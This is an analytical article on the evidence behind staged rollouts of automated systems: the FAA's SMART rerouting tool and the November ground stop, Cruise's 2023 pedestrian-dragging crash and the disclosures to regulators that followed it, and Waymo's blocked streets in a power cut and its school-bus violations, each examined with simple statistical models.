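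These savings are plausible, and the airlines that pay for the fuel support the tool. But in AVweb's account of the announcement, the FAA does not explain what it compared the flights with. A reroute may save 10 minutes compared with the route the airline first filed, but less compared with the one a dispatcher would have found without SMART. The average also leaves out any delay the rerouted flights caused to other flights. Online services face the same problem, called interference, when they compare two versions of a service.

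The figures are even weaker evidence of safety. The FAA did not report whether any of the 180 reroutes went wrong. If none did, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/180, or about 1.7% per rerouted flight. A fault affecting one reroute in 60 would be consistent with that record and, at 3.6 reroutes a day, would occur about every 17 days.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because reroutes come in clusters. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. If the FAA's total of 180 includes them, they make up 16% of it. Those flights probably depended on the same weather forecast, so they are closer to one test of SMART than to 29. If the 180 reroutes came from 15 spells of bad weather, and a bad forecast would spoil every reroute in a spell, the exact 95% bound is 18% per spell.

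Several other figures would have been more useful at the gate, but the FAA had not made them public by the start of December.

| Unpublished information | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Recommendations made, and rejections at each review | How often people had to stop a bad suggestion |
| Forecast error | Whether storms and congestion appeared where and when SMART predicted |
| Gate criteria | Whether the results on day 50 met a standard set in advance |

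Delta said that Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations (86%) on 4 November. It did not say why they turned down the other eight. SMART may have been wrong about the weather, or its recommendations may have arrived too late or conflicted with something the local staff knew.

Forecast error is probably the most valuable item in the table. The FAA can score a forecast whether or not anyone acts on it, so 50 days of operation should have produced far more forecasts to check than the 180 reroutes. The FAA could also run SMART in shadow mode in regions that were not yet using it and score those forecasts too.

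The scores would have to separate routes wrongly marked as closed from routes wrongly marked as open. Flights lose time in the first case, but in the second they may fly towards a storm and have to turn back or divert. Guy said that SMART often finds routes open that the older system would have treated as closed, because it has better weather information.

Bedford gave Congress an example that the FAA could check in the same way. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could run SMART on the data available that morning and compare its forecast with the storm's actual path. One success would prove little, but a fair test would be to repeat this for a few hundred past storms, including ones that older forecasts predicted correctly.

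### What a regional trial can miss

SMART is meant to plan for the whole network. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told KUNR that it looks for the best path for every flight across the country. A trial in a few regions therefore tests it only in part. The following is analysis, and no source used here reports that any of the problems it describes has occurred.

The reroutes may interact. If SMART moves four flights out of a storm's way, they will probably find room elsewhere, but if it moves 40, several may head for the same gap between two storms. The number of possible pairs rises from six to 780, although only flights close together in space and time would affect each other. A single national planner might handle this better than 22 centres working separately, because it can take all the flights into account at once, but a trial with 3.6 reroutes a day hardly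 tests that ability.

People may also accept only part of a plan. Suppose five reroutes work well only if all five happen, and local facilities accept each one independently with the 86% probability seen in Atlanta. The chance that they accept all five is just under half, and the airlines' decisions could lower it further. SMART updates its advice as conditions change and may recover well from a partly accepted plan, but the FAA would need to test that too.

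Weather varies by region and season, and the 50 days from early autumn to early November included neither winter snow and ice nor high-summer thunderstorms. Extending the validation to 20 December would have helped only a little. A trial designed to cover this variation would have needed to run for most of a year or replay many past storms.

The reviewers' workload also grows. Atlanta-area facilities handled 58 recommendations on 4 November. At five minutes each (an assumed figure), the specialists in Washington would need about five hours to review them. If six regions had that many on the same day, the same specialists would have 348 to review, which would take 29 hours, and the Command Center would have to review whatever they forwarded. Each local facility would still see only its own share, so the bottleneck would be in the two offices that serve the whole country. Waymo's remote support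 staff can become overloaded in a similar way when many robotaxis need help at once.

Unless the FAA hires more reviewers or lets software sort the recommendations first, the specialists will have to spend less time on each one or let some wait until the weather has changed. These problems probably wouldn't appear in a small trial.

### How extra oversight can hide a fault

People usually supervise a pilot programme more closely than the system they run afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that this may mask coordination problems that emerge only when human involvement falls. They offer no experiment to support the warning, and they write about AI agents that work together within one organisation, not about air traffic. But the reasoning applies to any system whose mistakes people correct before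 they take effect.

Suppose 5% of SMART's suggestions are bad, and each of the FAA's three reviews stops a share of the bad ones that reach it. The table shows how many would get past all three.

| Share of bad suggestions stopped at each review | Share that passes all three reviews | Bad reroutes per 1,000 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 70% | 2.7% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.25 |

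The tool is equally good in every row. With careful reviewers, a trial of 200 suggestions would have a 99% chance of ending without a bad reroute, but tired or hurried reviewers would let through 125 times as many bad reroutes. We would therefore learn very little from a clean trial with careful reviewers about SMART, or about what will happen when the same people have six times as much to read.

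The table is also based on the assumption that the reviews are independent, which is optimistic. If all three groups use the same incorrect weather picture, they may all approve the same bad route. A local manager who knows that two other offices have already checked a suggestion may also examine it less closely.

Officials have not proposed removing any of the reviews, and Duffy says that humans will always manage the airspace. The more likely danger for SMART is that the reviews become less thorough as the volume grows and people get used to approving what they see.

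An operator can guard against this by counting every correction as a failure of the tool, even if no flight was affected. It can also run the last part of the pilot with only as many reviewers per recommendation as it plans to have later. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting a malfunctioning agent into a system to see whether the rest of the system can handle the fault. The equivalent for SMART would be to slip deliberately bad routes into a training exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues also advise operators to compare each stage's findings with those of the previous stage, and to investigate any discrepancy before moving on.

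### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, the FAA stopped takeoffs across the country. The ground stop began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November and ended at 8:15 p.m. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although not all because of the ground stop.

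Officials attribute the ground stop to a telecommunications failure. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work appeared to trigger problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, which interrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres. L3Harris blocked both sites, and the network recovered.

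On the evening of the failure, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no initial indication of a link to SMART, but that nobody could rule anything out yet, according to Carr in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*. Duffy and Air Space Intelligence both denied that SMART was responsible. AVweb reports that the FAA has since ruled it out, saying that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

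The case against SMART rests on timing, which isn't proof on its own. Telecommunications failures disrupted US flights before SMART existed. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that one stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours in September 2025. National stops are much rarer, but Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error* describes one caused by a damaged data file in January 2023.

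On 21 September, the day SMART launched, an outage halted flights across the Northeast. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) attributes the outage to a blown circuit in Philadelphia and a backup line that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut. Someone judging by dates alone would have blamed the new software.

Such coincidences are not very unlikely. SMART had three expansion dates by mid-November. If outages large enough to make the news happen at random six times a year, the chance that at least one would fall on one of those dates or in the three days after it is about 18%. A national ground stop is rarer, which makes the coincidence more striking, but the timing still does not show how SMART could have caused the failure.

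The physical evidence points to the routers. The excess traffic came from two sites where technicians had recently changed equipment, and the network stabilised after L3Harris blocked those sites. This is stronger evidence than the order of events, because the problem stopped when L3Harris removed the suspected cause. It is also stronger than the FAA's stated reason, which rules out only a direct data feed. The investigation was still open on 15 November, and officials had not decided whether the router or its installation was at fault. No independent body had published a finding.

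The network upgrade was also a gradual change to a live system. L3Harris and its partners had completed more than 70% of the planned move to fibre, and Duffy said technicians had done this kind of work thousands of times without such a problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 replacements without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not a single failure that spread to most of the country. New routers were also running alongside old equipment that could not handle the flood, which is the kind of mixed state described earlier.

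The ground stop also makes SMART's results harder to interpret. A comparison of delays before and after 10 November would include thousands of cancellations unrelated to the tool. The FAA would have to exclude the stop and the days of recovery, and ideally decide how before looking at the results.

### The argument over the expansion

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so cannot judge its effect on controllers. Nelson points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that this does not mean nobody tested the tool. Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for the dispatchers' union on government affairs, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART's impact "remains to be seen".

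On 9 October more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about safety testing and oversight. They asked what standards the tool had to meet before the FAA expanded it, how it would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident, according to AVweb. They also wrote that frontline safety workers had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said in a statement that controllers had received no training on the tool before it came into use there (quoted in Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*).

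Four days later, 23 Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the programme. According to MeriTalk, their questions include whether the FAA has measurable standards for safety and reliability, and why it began in some of the country's most congested airspace. The FAA could reasonably answer that a congestion tool is of little use in quiet airspace. That reasoning would equally support running the tool in shadow mode in Washington or starting live reroutes somewhere simpler.

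After the national expansion, 24 Democrats wrote to Bedford on 24 November. They called SMART a "largely untested system" and asked for the validation data and the FAA's outage plans, according to CNA. They also pointed to reports that the agency may have punished staff who questioned the safety of such a fast rollout. These allegations are unproven, but if true, they weaken the evidence from the trial, because a trial with human reviewers depends on those reviewers reporting problems.

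The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. Bedford then defended the expansion before the House aviation subcommittee on 1 December. According to MeriTalk, he said that SMART is separate from the equipment in towers and centres, and that controllers keep their authority over aircraft separation. He said the FAA expanded it because airlines and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He added that the agency had embedded a safety officer in the programme and was still validating the tool with airlines.

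Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, replied that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, their unions should be saying so, but they were saying the opposite. Hank Johnson of Georgia asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned the safety officer and SMART's separation from controllers' systems but did not name a benchmark.

Bedford's points support the claim that a fault in SMART would do limited harm, which is a serious argument for moving faster than with a system that steers aircraft. They do not show that the tool works well, and requests from users show that they want it, not that it is ready. The safety officer's work might answer Johnson's question, but only if the FAA publishes what the officer checked and found.

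There is also a fair case for wider testing, because flights around Washington cannot show the FAA how SMART handles Chicago or Denver. Another 40 days at the early rate would have added about 144 reroutes, mostly in the same four regions, and lowered the bound on the failure rate only from 1.7% to 0.9%. But the FAA could have learned much about the other regions in shadow mode, and little would have been lost by waiting. At the early rate, the delay would have meant forgoing 24 hours of savings in flying time. Even if use had grown in proportion to the number of regions, from four to 22, the figure would have been about 130 hours, spread over the whole country.

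The Democrats' case has weaknesses too. All the signatories belong to the party opposed to the administration, and their worry that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information fits a chatbot better than a forecasting tool. FedScoop reported that Beyer was partly reassured after speaking to Bedford. But their central request is for the criteria and data behind the decision, which any operator with a working rollout gate should be able to provide in an afternoon. By early December the FAA had published no reply to the November letter, and the GAO had published no audit.

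## Cruise in San Francisco: a rare accident after the permit stages were passed

California's gates for driverless cars are permits with public rules, whereas the FAA has not published the criteria for its gate. By 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), held every permit it needed to sell driverless rides in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

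### The permits Cruise had obtained

Two state agencies issued the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a company could test or deploy its cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether it could charge for rides.

A company first tested its cars with a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel and could take over. To test without one, it needed a communication link between each car and remote staff, and a plan for how police and fire crews should deal with the cars. To deploy the cars outside a test programme, it had to certify that its own testing showed they were safe. The CPUC then required a passenger safety plan before it allowed paid driverless rides.

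The permit stages relied heavily on the company's own tests and assurances, and they set no minimum mileage. New regulations introduced minimum mileages in 2026, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Cruise launched its driverless service in September 2021 and began charging fares in June 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to sell rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. City officials had objected. They said that driverless cars had already obstructed firefighters and other first responders more than 50 times, and that the CPUC approved the expansion without setting conditions to prevent further obstruction.

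About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and its passenger was injured. Cruise's *Further Update on Emergency Vehicle Collision* explains that buildings hid the truck until it was close to the intersection, and that it was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The car recognised the siren and braked, but not in time. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, as the safety engineer Koopman (2024) recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. This did not make the remaining cars safer per mile, and the accident this section is about happened about six weeks later.

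### Why the car drove on

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

The Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. The Cruise car tracked her correctly as she walked across its lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic made her stop. The software predicted movements for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's own path. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking.

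As she tumbled over the Nissan, the Cruise car's software recognised her only intermittently. She landed about 21 feet from the point where the car would hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if the software had requested braking when she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. The software requested braking half a second later because it detected an obstacle it could not identify, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

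| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detected a collision but placed it at the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It started to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car |
| 5.8 | The software noticed that the wheel rotations did not match and began to stop the car |
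| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

The software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked an object nearby. The pedestrian was lying too low and too close for the car's laser sensors to detect more than one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision of this kind, but to pull over into the outermost lane, out of the traffic, after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software searched for a place to stop further on.

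The car never recognised that it was dragging a person. It stopped because of the mismatch in its wheels, and Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the accident. The car acted as programmed on the information it had, so a check for broken parts would not have revealed the problem.

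Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent thinks the impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman replies that a computer can react faster than a human, and that Exponent's own braking calculation shows there was time. He adds that the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane. They agree about what happened next. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

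Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff. He suspects that Cruise's designers made it move so soon because stalled robotaxis had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. This is conjecture, but learning from early stages does carry this kind of danger. Blocked traffic is common and draws complaints, so a company has a strong reason to fix it, and the fix may increase a much rarer danger that the company has not yet seen.

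### One collision in 10 to 100 million miles

After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the fault might cause harm. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By its count, the October accident was the first time in over five million miles of driving that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian.

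Suppose such collisions happen independently, at an average of one every M miles. The number in d miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean d/M, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−d/M).

If such a collision happens on average once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 39%. At one every 100 million miles, the chance is 5%. So even at the worse end of Cruise's estimate, the fleet had a 61% chance of reaching five million miles without such a collision.

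| Miles driven | Chance of at least one collision, if one per 10 million miles | If one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (California's minimum since 2026) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 million (Cruise by October 2023) | 39% | 5% |
| 30 million | 95% | 26% |
| 300 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

The five million miles are Cruise's figure for its total driving. If they include miles with a safety driver, the driverless fleet drove fewer than five million and had a smaller chance of encountering the fault.

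A gate based on trouble-free driving would have needed 30 to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of revealing the fault, six to sixty times as many as Cruise had driven. The recall covers software produced from 26 October 2021 on, so the fault was probably already present when Cruise began charging for rides, when the CPUC approved the expansion and when the DMV halved the fleet.

The estimate is uncertain because one accident in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million (95% interval). Cruise narrowed this range with simulations, but the recall report gives only their result, and the company had an interest in showing that the problem was rare.

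A fault that rarely appears in ordinary driving may appear often in a test designed to trigger it. According to Cruise, this fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. Such collisions are rare on the road, but engineers can create hundreds in simulation or with dummies. Within about a month, Cruise had used its data and simulations to find the cause and develop a fix. It could probably have done the same before the accident if someone had thought to test for the fault, but it is doubtful that anyone would have. Koopman reports that staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car should have kept track of the pedestrian through the Nissan's impact.

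### What Cruise told the regulators

The DMV could judge Cruise's cars only by what it knew about them. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel. That day the company briefed the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the accident and answer questions. Internet problems probably kept the regulators from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

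City officials saw the same video that afternoon without interruptions. They noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath and asked to see the video again. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played, or tried to play, the whole video, but it could not be certain and did not interview the regulators.

Koopman notes that Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA. On 19 October the company sent the CPUC the full video with a written account in which it mentioned the car pulling over but not the dragging.

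Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude, and Cruise accepted its conclusions. The finding on intent warrants caution. Some employees told the firm they had heard that a colleague was relieved when the DMV did not ask about the dragging. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

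Whatever Cruise intended, the omission affected a pending approval decision, because the company was asking the DMV in the same weeks to let it expand its San Francisco fleet. Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October. Three days later, an official told the company that the department wanted to settle the questions about the accident before it moved on to that request. If the DMV had decided before it received the video, it might have approved more cars without knowing the most important fact about the accident.

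The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how the fleet would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. It then recalled 950 units of its driving software. Cruise dated the recall report 2 November, but NHTSA gives the date as 7 November. Cruise said that with the updated software the car would have stayed where it was.

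Remote staff saw the collision within seconds, yet the driverless fleet stayed on California's roads for another 22 days. Koopman criticises Cruise for not taking its cars off the road at once. The chief executive had justified keeping them there by calling the accident an "extremely rare event". Cruise's later estimate supports him, but nobody had made it by 3 October. Assuming the fleet drove 500,000 miles in those 22 days, the chance of a second such collision was between 0.5% and 5%.

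Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than any likely fine for the omission would have. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000. By then, its California service had stopped, its chief executive had resigned, and it had cut 24% of its workforce.

### The rules California adopted in 2026

The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. A company still tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for deployment (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). But it now has to drive at least 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

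The mileage minimum would not have stopped Cruise, which had driven 50 times the required total before the accident. It is also too low to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. At the rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles cited earlier, an average human has an 83% chance of driving 100,000 miles without one. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 39% chance. The minimum mainly keeps out companies with very little experience or very frequent faults.

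Other changes relate more directly to what went wrong. Companies must prepare a safety case covering their hardware, software and operations. A good safety case would explain what information the car needs before it moves after a collision, and regulators could review this without waiting for an accident. The rules also set standards for remote staff and expand the reporting of collisions, system failures and hard braking. Hard braking happens often enough for reports of it to reveal some problems early, but they would not have revealed a fault that began only after the car had hit someone.

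The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, without suspending its permit. It can still revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the regulations do not define the term. The DMV therefore has to decide case by case how much risk is too much, as it did in 2023.

### Whether the stages failed

Koopman traces Cruise's problems to its decision to remove safety drivers, which he thinks it made too early, for business and publicity reasons. He also thinks the repeated incidents with emergency crews should have been a warning. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), either a safety driver or a rule requiring the car to wait for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging.

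This is a convincing way to prevent the injury, but a less convincing way to find the fault. A safety driver would probably have kept the car still after the impact. Cruise would then have had a record of a collision followed by a human takeover, and would have had to simulate what would have happened next to learn that the car was about to drive on. The human reviewers of the FAA's SMART tool can hide its mistakes in the same way.

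The stages also arguably worked. They had exposed other faults while the fleet was still small. In 2022, after a crash during a left turn, Cruise updated the affected cars and then recalled the software. It recalled another 300 units in April 2023, according to its earlier *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The dragging fault had injured one person by the time the DMV stopped the service. If Cruise had launched with 100,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day, its estimate implies a collision of this kind every one to ten days.

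On this evidence, the small fleet did limit the harm, although Cruise drove so few miles in the three weeks after the accident that it would probably have avoided a second one anyway. It is unfair to blame the permit stages for not finding the fault through driving alone, since no affordable test stage would have been long enough. A fairer criticism is that they left the car with too much authority. California and Cruise had expanded the service step by step, adding hours, streets and fares, but the car could decide for itself to move after hitting someone.

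Cruise could have withheld that one function until it had better evidence, while expanding the rest of the service. Cars would then have blocked lanes more often, which matters in a city where robotaxis had already delayed fire crews. In this accident the car would not have waited long, because the remote staff were connected within five seconds.

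## Waymo's expansion: faults that come with fleet size and new places

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven many times as far as Cruise had by October 2023 and has a good crash record. Few of its main problems since late 2025 involved a crash, so they hardly show up in that record. Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, and others drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta.

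### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo usually opens a city in four steps. First, its staff drive the cars to build a detailed map. Second, the cars drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel who can take over. Third, they carry employees with nobody at the wheel. Fourth, they carry the public. Waymo adds neighbourhoods, freeways and airports later.

A car with a specialist on board seldom needs help from remote staff, so the employee rides are the first real test of the remote staff, and those rides involve only a few cars. Once the public service opens, it can grow for years without another formal step.

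Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and is preparing to operate in about a dozen more, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

Robotaxi density varies greatly between the cities. The table uses Bloomberg's estimates from Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). Most are minimums, so the densities are approximate.

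| City | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | 1.4 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 0.8 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 0.6 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 | 0.3 |

Waymo says its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. EVwire reports that, by the company's calculation, the cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 155 injury crashes, compared with about 860 for human drivers.

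*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

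The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also finds that the cars crash less often than people do. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, though, IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders depend on the company for the mileage they need to calculate a crash rate.

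This is strong evidence about common crashes, but it is almost no help in judging other kinds of failure, since a hundred cars could block a hundred junctions without changing the crash rate.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at some of them, the car first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

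So many of these requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the cars that stood waiting for answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

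Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company is now adjusting the rule to fit its current scale.

An invented example shows how such a rule can work for years and then fail within an hour. A remote support desk can clear 60 requests an hour. If they arrive at random at an average of λ per hour, the simplest queueing model gives an average time from request to answer of

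1/(60 − λ) hours.

At 30 requests an hour, a car waits two minutes on average. At 50 it waits six minutes, and at 55 it waits twelve. The desk is still keeping up, but a small increase in requests now adds a lot of delay.

At 200 requests an hour the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing, by 140 cars an hour. After three hours, 420 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait seven hours. If the power comes back at that moment and requests fall to 50 an hour, the desk shortens the queue by only ten cars an hour and needs 42 hours to clear it. In practice, many cars would drop their requests once the lights were working, but those stuck behind other cars could not drive away.

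Waymo's post gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so the real backlog may have been much smaller than this one.

### Why a small fleet would not have revealed the problem

Now suppose that each car asks for help once every ten hours on an ordinary day and twice an hour during a power cut. The same desk, which clears 60 requests an hour, would face these loads:

| Cars | Requests per hour, ordinary day | Requests per hour, power cut |
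|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 |
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 |

A stage with 25 cars would pass even during a power outage. Waymo's experience of smaller outages fits this pattern. With 100 cars, the ordinary workload uses only a sixth of the desk's capacity, so a manager looking at daily figures would see no reason to hire more staff. The danger depends on how many cars request help at the same time, and ordinary days provide almost no information about that.

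Robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed in images of the outage. Staff may then have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if remote support deals with each car separately. This would rarely happen with only five cars spread across a city.

Waymo responded by sending the whole fleet updates with information about regional outages, so that the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars send staff fewer requests as a result, the queue should shorten. The cars will also make some decisions alone that a person used to check. That is probably the right choice, since a car stopped in a junction can hold up an ambulance. But staff had confirmed some of the 7,000 crossings, so the total does not show how well the cars perform with fewer checks.

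### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October under the subject *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

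Austin's school district found the same problem. It wrote on 20 November that five incidents that month had followed software updates meant to fix it, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In another case described by the district's lawyer, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused.

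On 5 December Waymo announced a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent updates were sufficient and that it would not suspend service. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped or stopping for a school bus would sometimes move off before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. Waymo had finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

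The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus's extended stop arms. The car had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote staff the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" and drove on after an agent in Michigan answered no. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

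This incident in Austin had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The software correctly stopped and requested help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. So the update could have fixed the original fault completely without preventing this violation. The human check had also failed in San Francisco, where it was too slow.

Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week without a collision and do better than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Near a school in Santa Monica that January, a Waymo car braking from 17 miles per hour hit a child who had run into the road, causing minor injuries. No school bus was involved, according to the published account, and federal investigators are examining the case separately.

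### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The number of incidents alone cannot show that the update achieved nothing. The count covers about three months of the school year before the update and nearly twelve months after it, when the fleet was growing. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first three months and 25 in the next twelve, and the average fleet doubled. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate per car would have fallen by more than 80%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points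 out that NHTSA has kept the total count out of its public filing. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how the actual rate changed.

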